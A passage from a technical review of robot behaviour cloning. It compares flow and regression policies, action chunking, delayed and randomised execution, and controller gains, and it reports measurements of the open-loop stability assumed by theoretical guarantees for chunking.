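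The third test is less conclusive than the other two. Flow led 78% to 58% on the original human demonstrations, and replacing them with deterministic ones reduced its lead from 20 points to 8. Some of the advantage may therefore come from variation in human behaviour, even if that variation does not form separate clusters of actions.

A different explanation is that many small steps let a flow policy react more sharply to what it sees. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this. Suppose the actions for each observation follow a single-peaked distribution of a certain kind, with a parameter κ that is larger for narrower distributions. If the network's output changes at a rate of at most L as the observation changes, then an exact flow policy has a slope of at most

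L · √(1 + 1/κ)

For a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1, this limits the policy to about 1.4 times the steepness of the network, even with infinitely many steps. In a separate test, flow and regression networks of the same size both failed to reproduce the rapid oscillations of sin(1/x).

They also measured how strongly trained policies reacted to small changes in the state. The average slope was 1.71 for regression and 1.41 for flow on Tool Hang, and 0.90 and 0.45 on the T-shaped block. Regression was steeper on every task they measured. The lower bound for simple policies weakens as the imitator gets steeper, but flow policies do not seem to benefit from this. These figures are averages over 100 states, however, so they could miss a steep slope in one direction.

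### A two-step policy that nearly matches flow

To find out what does help on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues removed parts of the flow policy one at a time. They ended up with what they call a minimal iterative policy, which runs one network twice. The network receives the observation o, a draft action and a number marking the stage:

first guess = π(o, 0, 0)

final action = π(o, 0.9 × first guess, 0.9)

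Both outputs are trained with squared error against the expert's action a. During training, the second step receives 0.9a + 0.1z as its draft, where z is random noise. The policy uses no noise when the robot acts, so the same observation always leads to the same output.

| Policy | Noise during training | Steps when acting | Performance on difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | 1 | Below flow |
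| One step with noise | Yes | 1 | About the same as regression |
| Two steps without noise | No | 2 | Worse than regression |
| Minimal iterative policy | Yes | 2 | About the same as flow |
| Flow | Yes | 9 | Best, or close to it |

Two steps without noise bring no benefit because the second step always receives exactly 0.9a during training, so the network only has to divide by 0.9 to get the right answer. When the robot acts, the network applies the same rule to its own first guess and returns that guess unchanged. Noise makes the second step's input unreliable, so the network has to use the observation to correct it. Pan and colleagues compare this to adding noise to an expert's demonstrations.

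The results were similar with the pretrained model. On LIBERO-10, the hardest of the four LIBERO suites tested, ordinary regression succeeded in 78.0% of runs, flow in 81.6% and the minimal iterative policy in 82.2%.

In theory, a diffusion policy can escape the lower bound because its randomness varies with the state. But the minimal iterative policy uses no randomness when it acts, and flow policies perform almost as well when their starting noise is fixed at zero, so their advantage on precise tasks must come from something other than this randomness. If such a policy were smooth and executed one action at a time, it would be simple, and the lower bound would apply to it.

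Accuracy on the demonstrations doesn't explain the advantage either, because regression, flow and the minimal iterative policy had similar errors on held-out data. Pan and colleagues therefore looked at states slightly off the expert's path. There, flow and the minimal iterative policy chose actions closer to combinations of the expert's actions in neighbouring states than regression did. Pan and colleagues call this manifold adherence and suspect that it reduces the errors that matter most in precise work. However, they know of no mechanism that would make iterative policies better at it than regression.

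The comparison also provides little evidence about one-step policies. The usual set-up used chunking for both flow and regression, so their equal results may mean that chunking had already removed most of the compounding error. The simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, in contrast, included a diffusion policy that executed single actions.

### Chunks and delays on the same benchmarks

Lazzati and colleagues, whose theorems treat chunks and delays alike, also compared the two in experiments. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions at a time, then ran the same networks in different ways. For one-step execution, the robot used only the first action of each prediction, and for chunking it usually used the first ten. A delayed policy took each action from a chunk predicted several steps earlier.

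The largest test used Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policies saw camera images and acted twenty times a second. One-step execution succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunks of ten in 89.2%, and a delay of five steps in 94.0%. As in the theorems, the improvement can't come from making fewer decisions.

Training on chunks doesn't explain it either, because the one-step policy used the same network. Training on chunks did improve one-step execution over a network trained to predict only single actions. But it didn't meaningfully help at a delay of five steps, where a network trained directly on delayed actions did just as well.

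On the more precise Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the gain from chunking. The policies received exact object positions instead of images and learned from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns show other ways of running the same networks, explained below.

| Task | One step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Average over delays |
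|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

On Tool Hang, chunking added 47 points to the success rate of a diffusion policy. Pan and colleagues found a 20-point difference between flow and regression on the same task. The set-ups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that how a robot executes its predictions can matter more than whether it generates them by regression or flow.

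A delay can also be too long. In a comparison using three trained networks on Libero-10, the success rate fell from 86.7% with a delay of five steps to 64.1% with a delay of fifteen. With chunks of fifteen steps, the success rate was still 88.2%.

### Pauses in the demonstrations

Human demonstrators behave differently from the experts in the theorems. In one Libero task, a person steers the robot arm down to a drawer handle, grasps it and pulls. Lazzati and colleagues noticed that the demonstrators often pause at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The scene hardly changes during the pause, but the demonstrator's next action depends on how long the pause has lasted.

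A one-step policy can't reproduce this. Suppose the demonstrator always waits ten steps and then pulls. Each demonstration contains the same situation eleven times, ten times with the action "wait" and once with "pull", so the policy learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It then pulls immediately in 9% of runs, before the arm has a secure grip, and is still waiting after 20 steps in 15%. An observation from ten steps earlier solves the problem because it shows how far the arm was from the handle then, which reveals how long the arm has been waiting. A chunk that begins as the arm arrives can contain ten waits followed by a pull.

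Prediction errors on held-out demonstrations fit this account. Across Libero-90, an observation from half a second earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did. If people reacted only to the current state, the current observation should have been the best predictor. In the drawer task, the one-step policy's predictions were about as good as the delayed policy's except around step 80, when the demonstrator paused.

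One-step policies were also slower when they succeeded. On Tool Hang, their successful runs took 494 steps on average, compared with 441 for policies using chunks of ten. Hesitation at the pauses could be one reason.

But pauses do not account for the whole gain. Lazzati and colleagues measured how much an older observation improved the predictions in each of the 90 tasks, and this correlated little with how much chunking improved success. In several tasks, a one-step policy predicted the demonstrator about as well as a delayed one but failed much more often when it acted, as one would expect if small errors compound.

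The lead of chunks over one-step execution shrank with more data, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. This also suggests that compounding errors contribute to the lead, since they do less damage when more demonstrations make the initial errors smaller. If the one-step policy's only handicap were its inability to represent pauses, more demonstrations would not remove it.

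Results from a large pretrained model give some support to the role of pauses. Lazzati and colleagues ran a version of π0.5, a successor to π0, that others had fine-tuned on Libero. On the Libero-Goal tasks, it succeeded in 92.5% of runs with one-step execution and 97.5% with chunks of ten. For their own diffusion policies, the figures were 62.7% and 96.5%. They suspect the gap is smaller for π0.5 partly because its training data had the pauses removed. But π0.5 differs from their policies in many other ways, so only comparing the same network trained with and without pauses could settle this.

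A policy that sees the full history could in principle represent any pause, but Lazzati and colleagues report that such policies usually perform very poorly, probably because a few dozen demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of possible histories. A single old observation gives the policy some of the same information without making learning much harder.

### Random delays and the ensemble explanation

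Since a fixed delay does not match chunking on the Robomimic tasks, chunks must have some further advantage there. One candidate is consistency, because the actions in a chunk come from a single sample and so belong to the same plan. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues kept the same observation for ten steps but generated a new chunk at every step and used only that step's action. This did as well as ordinary chunks on all four Robomimic tasks, and better on Libero-90. Consistency within a chunk therefore isn't necessary at this speed.

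They then randomised the delay. At every step, the policy picked a random delay from 0 to 9 steps, took the observation from that many steps ago, and executed the action it would have planned at that earlier step for the current one. Consecutive actions could come from quite different observations, and the robot never committed to a sequence. Random delays still scored within four points of chunking on every task in the table above, and scored higher than chunking on Libero-90.

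On Tool Hang, the success rate was 28.0% without a delay, 51.6% with a delay of two steps and 36.1% with a delay of four. A random mixture of delays from 0 to 9 reached 71.8%, which is hard to explain by the length of the delay alone.

Lazzati and colleagues propose that a chunked policy acts as an implicit ensemble. Engineers often combine predictors trained on different information because their errors partly cancel. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. Executing a chunk uses these predictions in turn, and random delays use them in random order, while a fixed delay uses only one.

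The last column of the table is a problem for this explanation. If the benefit came from errors cancelling out, averaging the predictions for all ten delays should work at least as well as picking one at random. Averaging improved accuracy on held-out demonstrations, but it succeeded in only 42.2% of runs on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomisation itself is essential, but they do not explain why.

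Combining five separately trained networks did even better, reaching at best 41.5% on Transport, where a single chunked policy reached 12.6%, and 87.6% on Tool Hang. Averaging the networks worked much better than choosing one at random on Transport, but choosing at random worked better on Tool Hang. These results show that ensembles are useful, though they take five times as much compute to train. They don't establish that chunking works because it is itself an ensemble.

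### Real arms and faster control

Lazzati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm with three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and placing it on the table, and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. They collected 50 demonstrations per task, chose the chunk length and delay in advance, and ran each method 50 times. One-step execution did poorly, and chunks of ten did much better. A fixed delay performed between the two, and random delays did as well as chunks or slightly better.

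Every policy in the real-robot test, including the nominal one-step policy, used an observation at least one step old so that the robot could keep moving while its computer worked out the next action. The test therefore compared a short delay with longer ones, which makes the poor results of one-step execution more notable.

The arm received 15 commands a second and the simulated robots 20. Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies no longer matched chunking at 50 to 60 commands a second. Performance improved considerably when they grouped actions in fives, so that the policy made only 10 to 12 decisions a second. They cite evidence that people guided by sight adjust their movements only two to ten times a second. At 50 steps a second, one human decision therefore spans several recorded actions, and a policy that chooses each action separately may break up the movement. Zhao and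 colleagues' two-armed robot records at 50 steps a second, so the finding that delays can replace chunks may not apply to it.

### How far the benchmarks support the theorem

The lower bound concerns a smooth, deterministic expert that reacts only to the current state. Most benchmark demonstrations come from people, who pause, vary their actions and respond late. Chunking can help with such data even if errors do not compound, because it can represent behaviour that a one-step policy can't. If chunking raises the success rate on human data, that result is therefore compatible with the theorem but does little to confirm it.

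The Tool Hang experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence, because chunks still helped when the expert was deterministic and Markovian. But it can't be used to distinguish between the remaining explanations, because an implicit ensemble might also help with such an expert, and in theory a delayed policy would too. Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of actions executed, while Lazzati and colleagues tested delays only on human demonstrations. Testing fixed and random delays with a deterministic expert would show how much of the gain requires the robot to commit to a sequence.

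More direct evidence for the role of stability comes from comparing Tool Hang with HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner on which chunking had done very badly. The expert on both tasks was a trained policy without pauses or randomness. On Tool Hang, the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm toward them, so small disturbances should die out during a chunk. HalfCheetah has no such controller. The stability guarantee could therefore explain why chunking helps on Tool Hang and hurts on HalfCheetah, while human pauses and ensembling could not. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues inferred the arm's stability from its type of controller.

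## Do robot tasks have the stability the guarantees assume?

Zhang and colleagues inferred the robot arm's stability from its low-level controller, which turns commanded positions into motor torques. The most common design is the proportional-derivative (PD) controller. For a joint at angle q with commanded angle a, the torque is

Kp · (a − q) − Kd · (speed of the joint)

plus a term that cancels gravity. The first part acts like a spring of stiffness Kp that pulls the joint toward a, and the second like a damper of strength Kd. Engineers call Kp and Kd the gains. If someone nudges the joint while the command stays the same, the spring pulls it back and the damper removes the energy. The policy's action is the command a, not the torque, so it faces a stable system even if the bare arm would not return by itself. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) had used a more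 local version of this idea, in which low-level controllers only have to stabilise the robot near the demonstrated trajectories.

This argument works best for an arm that moves in free space and receives absolute positions. The controller acts only on the joints, but the state also includes the objects. If the gripper pushes a can two centimetres to the left, the controller does not move the can back.

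Many policies also command movements relative to the current position, as in the Robomimic datasets. If a nudge moves the hand by one centimetre and the policy then commands the same movements as before, the hand stays one centimetre off. Lazzati and colleagues plotted a demonstration of the Robomimic task Square and found that, with rare exceptions, the hand's next position was close to its current position plus the commanded movement, which means ρ is close to 1.

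### Stiff controllers and soft ones

The gains also determine how much harm a wrong command does. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed a cloned policy whose command is off by ξ. Near the expert's path, the joint's deviation e follows

mass · (acceleration of e) = −Kp · e − Kd · (speed of e) + Kp · ξ

Kp appears twice because a stiffer spring pulls the joint back harder but also pushes it harder toward the wrong command. If the errors are independent from moment to moment with intensity σ², the deviation settles at a variance of

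σ² · Kp/(2Kd)

Doubling the stiffness doubles this variance, and doubling the damping halves it.

Seo then bounds the probability that a robot with J joints strays further than r from the expert's path within H steps:

P(failure) ≤ 2J(H + 1) · exp( −r² / (2J · amplification · action error) )

The amplification adds up the squared effects of past action errors on the current position, and it depends on the gains. The action error is the squared error on held-out demonstrations plus a margin for generalisation. The bound depends on the product of the amplification and the action error, so a policy with a lower held-out error can still fail more often if its amplification is larger.

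In a simulation of one joint with 50 commands a second, all four settings received the same random errors:

| Gains | Kp | Kd | Decay factor ρ per step | Runs that failed within a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, strong damping | 50 | 40 | 0.974 | 1% |
| Stiff, strong damping | 100 | 40 | 0.948 | 26% |
| Soft, weak damping | 50 | 20 | 0.943 | 22% |
| Stiff, weak damping | 100 | 20 | 0.819 | 75% |

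The decay rate alone is a poor guide to how well an imitator will do. The setting with the slowest decay failed least, because so little of each error entered the motion. The chunk-length formula ranks the settings in the opposite order. With L = C = 1, it requires about 240 actions per chunk for the safest setting and 20 for the most dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability uses a single constant C for both the starting gap and the action errors, so it can't represent a controller under which errors decay slowly but little error enters.

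Seo also trained neural networks on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a can. Every gain setting used the same expert trajectories, with the commands recalculated to match. The stiff, weakly damped setting had the lowest held-out error, 0.270, but 89.3% of its runs strayed too far from the expert's joint angles. The soft, strongly damped setting had an error of 0.679, and none of its runs strayed that far. The limit was generous, and exceeding it is not the same as dropping the can, so the ranking of the settings is more informative than the percentages.

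Soft, strongly damped gains also led to higher task success. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) compared controller gains on six simulated tasks, again with nearly identical expert trajectories. On block stacking, policies with soft, strongly damped gains succeeded in 85.1% of runs, against 39.0% for all other gains. On unloading a dish rack, the figures were 12.7% and 6.9%. These gains also did best on a real Franka arm, in a comparison of four settings with 100 separate human demonstrations for each. Existing robot datasets mostly show the tight tracking typical of stiff controllers, so many of them may have been collected with unfavourable gains.

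The theory explains less than these experiments might suggest, because it assumes that errors average out to zero and do not depend on the arm's position. If the command is always off by the same amount, the equation above gives a final deviation of exactly ξ, whatever the gains. The theory also leaves out the feedback that makes errors compound exponentially.

### Following one error through twelve tasks

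Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested open-loop stability directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa. For each state, the procedure was:

1. Add a small random error to the movement command. Its typical size matches a trained policy's error on held-out demonstrations.
2. Replay the remaining actions unchanged, and record how far this run is from one without the error.
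3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that distance over the next K steps. Its slope λ corresponds to log ρ, so it is negative if the error decays.
4. Average the slopes from eight such errors.

A state counts as stable if the average slope amounts to at least a halving over the K steps, and as unstable if it amounts to at least a doubling. In both cases, the slope must also be at least 2.365 times its standard error in magnitude. All other states are unresolved. The table gives results for states from the demonstrations, in per cent.

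| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 69.7 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 42.0 |
| Open Cabinet | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 74.4 |

Over 24 steps, no more than 5.5% of states were stable on any task. The results were similar for states that a trained policy reached by itself, so the lack of stable states isn't limited to the expert's path.

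Most unresolved states were unresolved because their slope was small rather than noisy. On Lift, 78% of all states failed the size test. A system can meet the theorem's assumption and still fail this test. With ρ = 0.98, for example, an error shrinks by 38% in 24 steps, which is too little for the label "stable". But lowering the threshold from a factor of 2 to 1.5 raised the stable share to at most 12.5%. The median slope was also positive on every task. On demonstration states it ranged from 0.007 on Coffee to 0.026 on Tool Hang, which means errors grew by about 0.7% to 2.6% a step. The data therefore provide little evidence that these systems reliably damp errors within about a second.

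### Why the 8-step figures look so much worse

Errors typically grew fast in the first few steps and then levelled off. A short window covers mainly the rise, while a longer one averages it with the flat part. Extending the window from 8 to 24 steps mostly reclassified unstable states as unresolved and hardly changed the share of stable ones.

A stable system's deviation can rise at first, because the definition of stability allows for this through the constant C. The safest joint in Seo's simulation is stable, with ρ = 0.974. If one command is wrong for a single step, the joint's deviation grows until the fifth step, because the joint needs time to gather speed and slow down, and then slowly fades. A line fitted from the first step onward has a slope of about 0.105 over 8 steps, which is above the threshold of 0.087, so the joint would count as unstable. Over 24 steps the slope is about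 −0.008, and the joint would count as unresolved.

The levelling off is harder to reconcile with the theorem, which requires errors to shrink eventually. Goyal attributes it to the geometry of the task, which limits how far two runs can separate. Relative commands could also explain it in some tasks. One wrong movement shifts the hand over a few steps, and later movements leave that shift unchanged. Repeating the test with absolute positions would help distinguish these explanations.

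### Replanning rarely turns growth into decay

Goyal then repeated the test with policies that chose a new action from the current observation at every step. These were diffusion policies trained for single tasks and GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's general-purpose robot model. The disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random numbers, so differences in sampling could not make them diverge.

Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable under replanning. Almost no states showed growth under replay and decay under replanning, though many moved from unstable to unresolved. Part of this apparent improvement may come from the difference in measurement windows. On Robomimic and MimicGen, the policies predicted only eight actions at a time, so the replay slopes cover 8 steps while the replanning slopes cover 24. The longer window alone turns many unstable states into unresolved ones.

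The shortage of stable states is consistent with the idea that policies learn little about correcting mistakes from clean demonstrations. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states, as in the noise-injection methods described earlier, but did not test whether doing so raises the share of stable states.

A diffusion policy can also destabilise a system for a different reason. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, studied a policy that removes only part of the noise before the robot moves on. The action then chases the expert's action instead of matching it at once. For a scalar linear system whose state grows at rate A when left alone, the loop is stable if the expert stabilises the system and

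σ < g · √(α/A)

Here σ is the spread of the expert's actions, g is a coefficient of the denoising process, and α is the speed of denoising relative to the robot. If the demonstrations are widely scattered or denoising is slow, the action lags too far behind.

If the system is stable by itself, this condition no longer applies, but the expert must still keep the system stable. A table in the paper lists such systems as stable with any expert, which contradicts the paper's equations. For example, if dx/dt = −x + u and the expert plays u = 2x, then dx/dt = x and the state grows.

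This result has little bearing on Goyal's measurements. The analysis assumes that the policy matches the expert's response exactly in every state, so there is no imitation error to amplify. It also leaves out the random part of denoising and covers only linear systems. The result does show that a perfect copy of a stabilising expert can fail if it reacts too slowly.

### One decay rate for a whole task

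The guarantee for chunks assumes that the same C and ρ hold for every state and every pair of runs, so a single ρ must cover contact as well as motion through free space. Contact makes this hard to satisfy. If a one-millimetre error determines whether the gripper catches a drawer handle, two runs that start in nearly the same state can end with the drawer open in one and closed in the other.

Goyal's slopes varied widely between states of the same task, and some of the variation was predictable. On tasks with enough stable examples, a network given camera images and joint readings ranked a random unstable state above a random stable one between 63% and 94% of the time. This suggests using longer chunks in some states than in others. Zhang and colleagues note that their theory can be adapted to slower decay or to stability that holds only locally. A local version would fit these tasks better,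 but would require ensuring that the robot stays in the region where it applies.

Chunking can still work when the theorem's stability condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Errors that persist without growing only add up. If every action shifts the hand by 0.1 millimetres and nothing corrects it, the hand is at most 40 millimetres off after 400 steps, and typically about 2 if the shifts point in random directions. But if a policy reacts to its own deviation and enlarges it by 5% a step, a single 0.1 millimetre shift exceeds a metre within 190 steps. Chunks interrupt that reaction even when the robot does not damp errors, although Lazzati and colleagues' worst case shows that this is not always enough. Chunks can also reproduce human pauses, a benefit unrelated to stability.

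Following a single disturbance doesn't show how errors accumulate in practice. Extending Tool Hang's median slope over a typical successful run of 441 steps would predict growth by a factor of about 95,000, which the levelling off contradicts. Goyal suggests that longer chunks may do better because they spread the early rise over more steps, but notes that the experiment can't establish this. A suitable test would add a fresh error whenever the policy replans, follow the robot to the end of the task, and repeat this for several chunk lengths.
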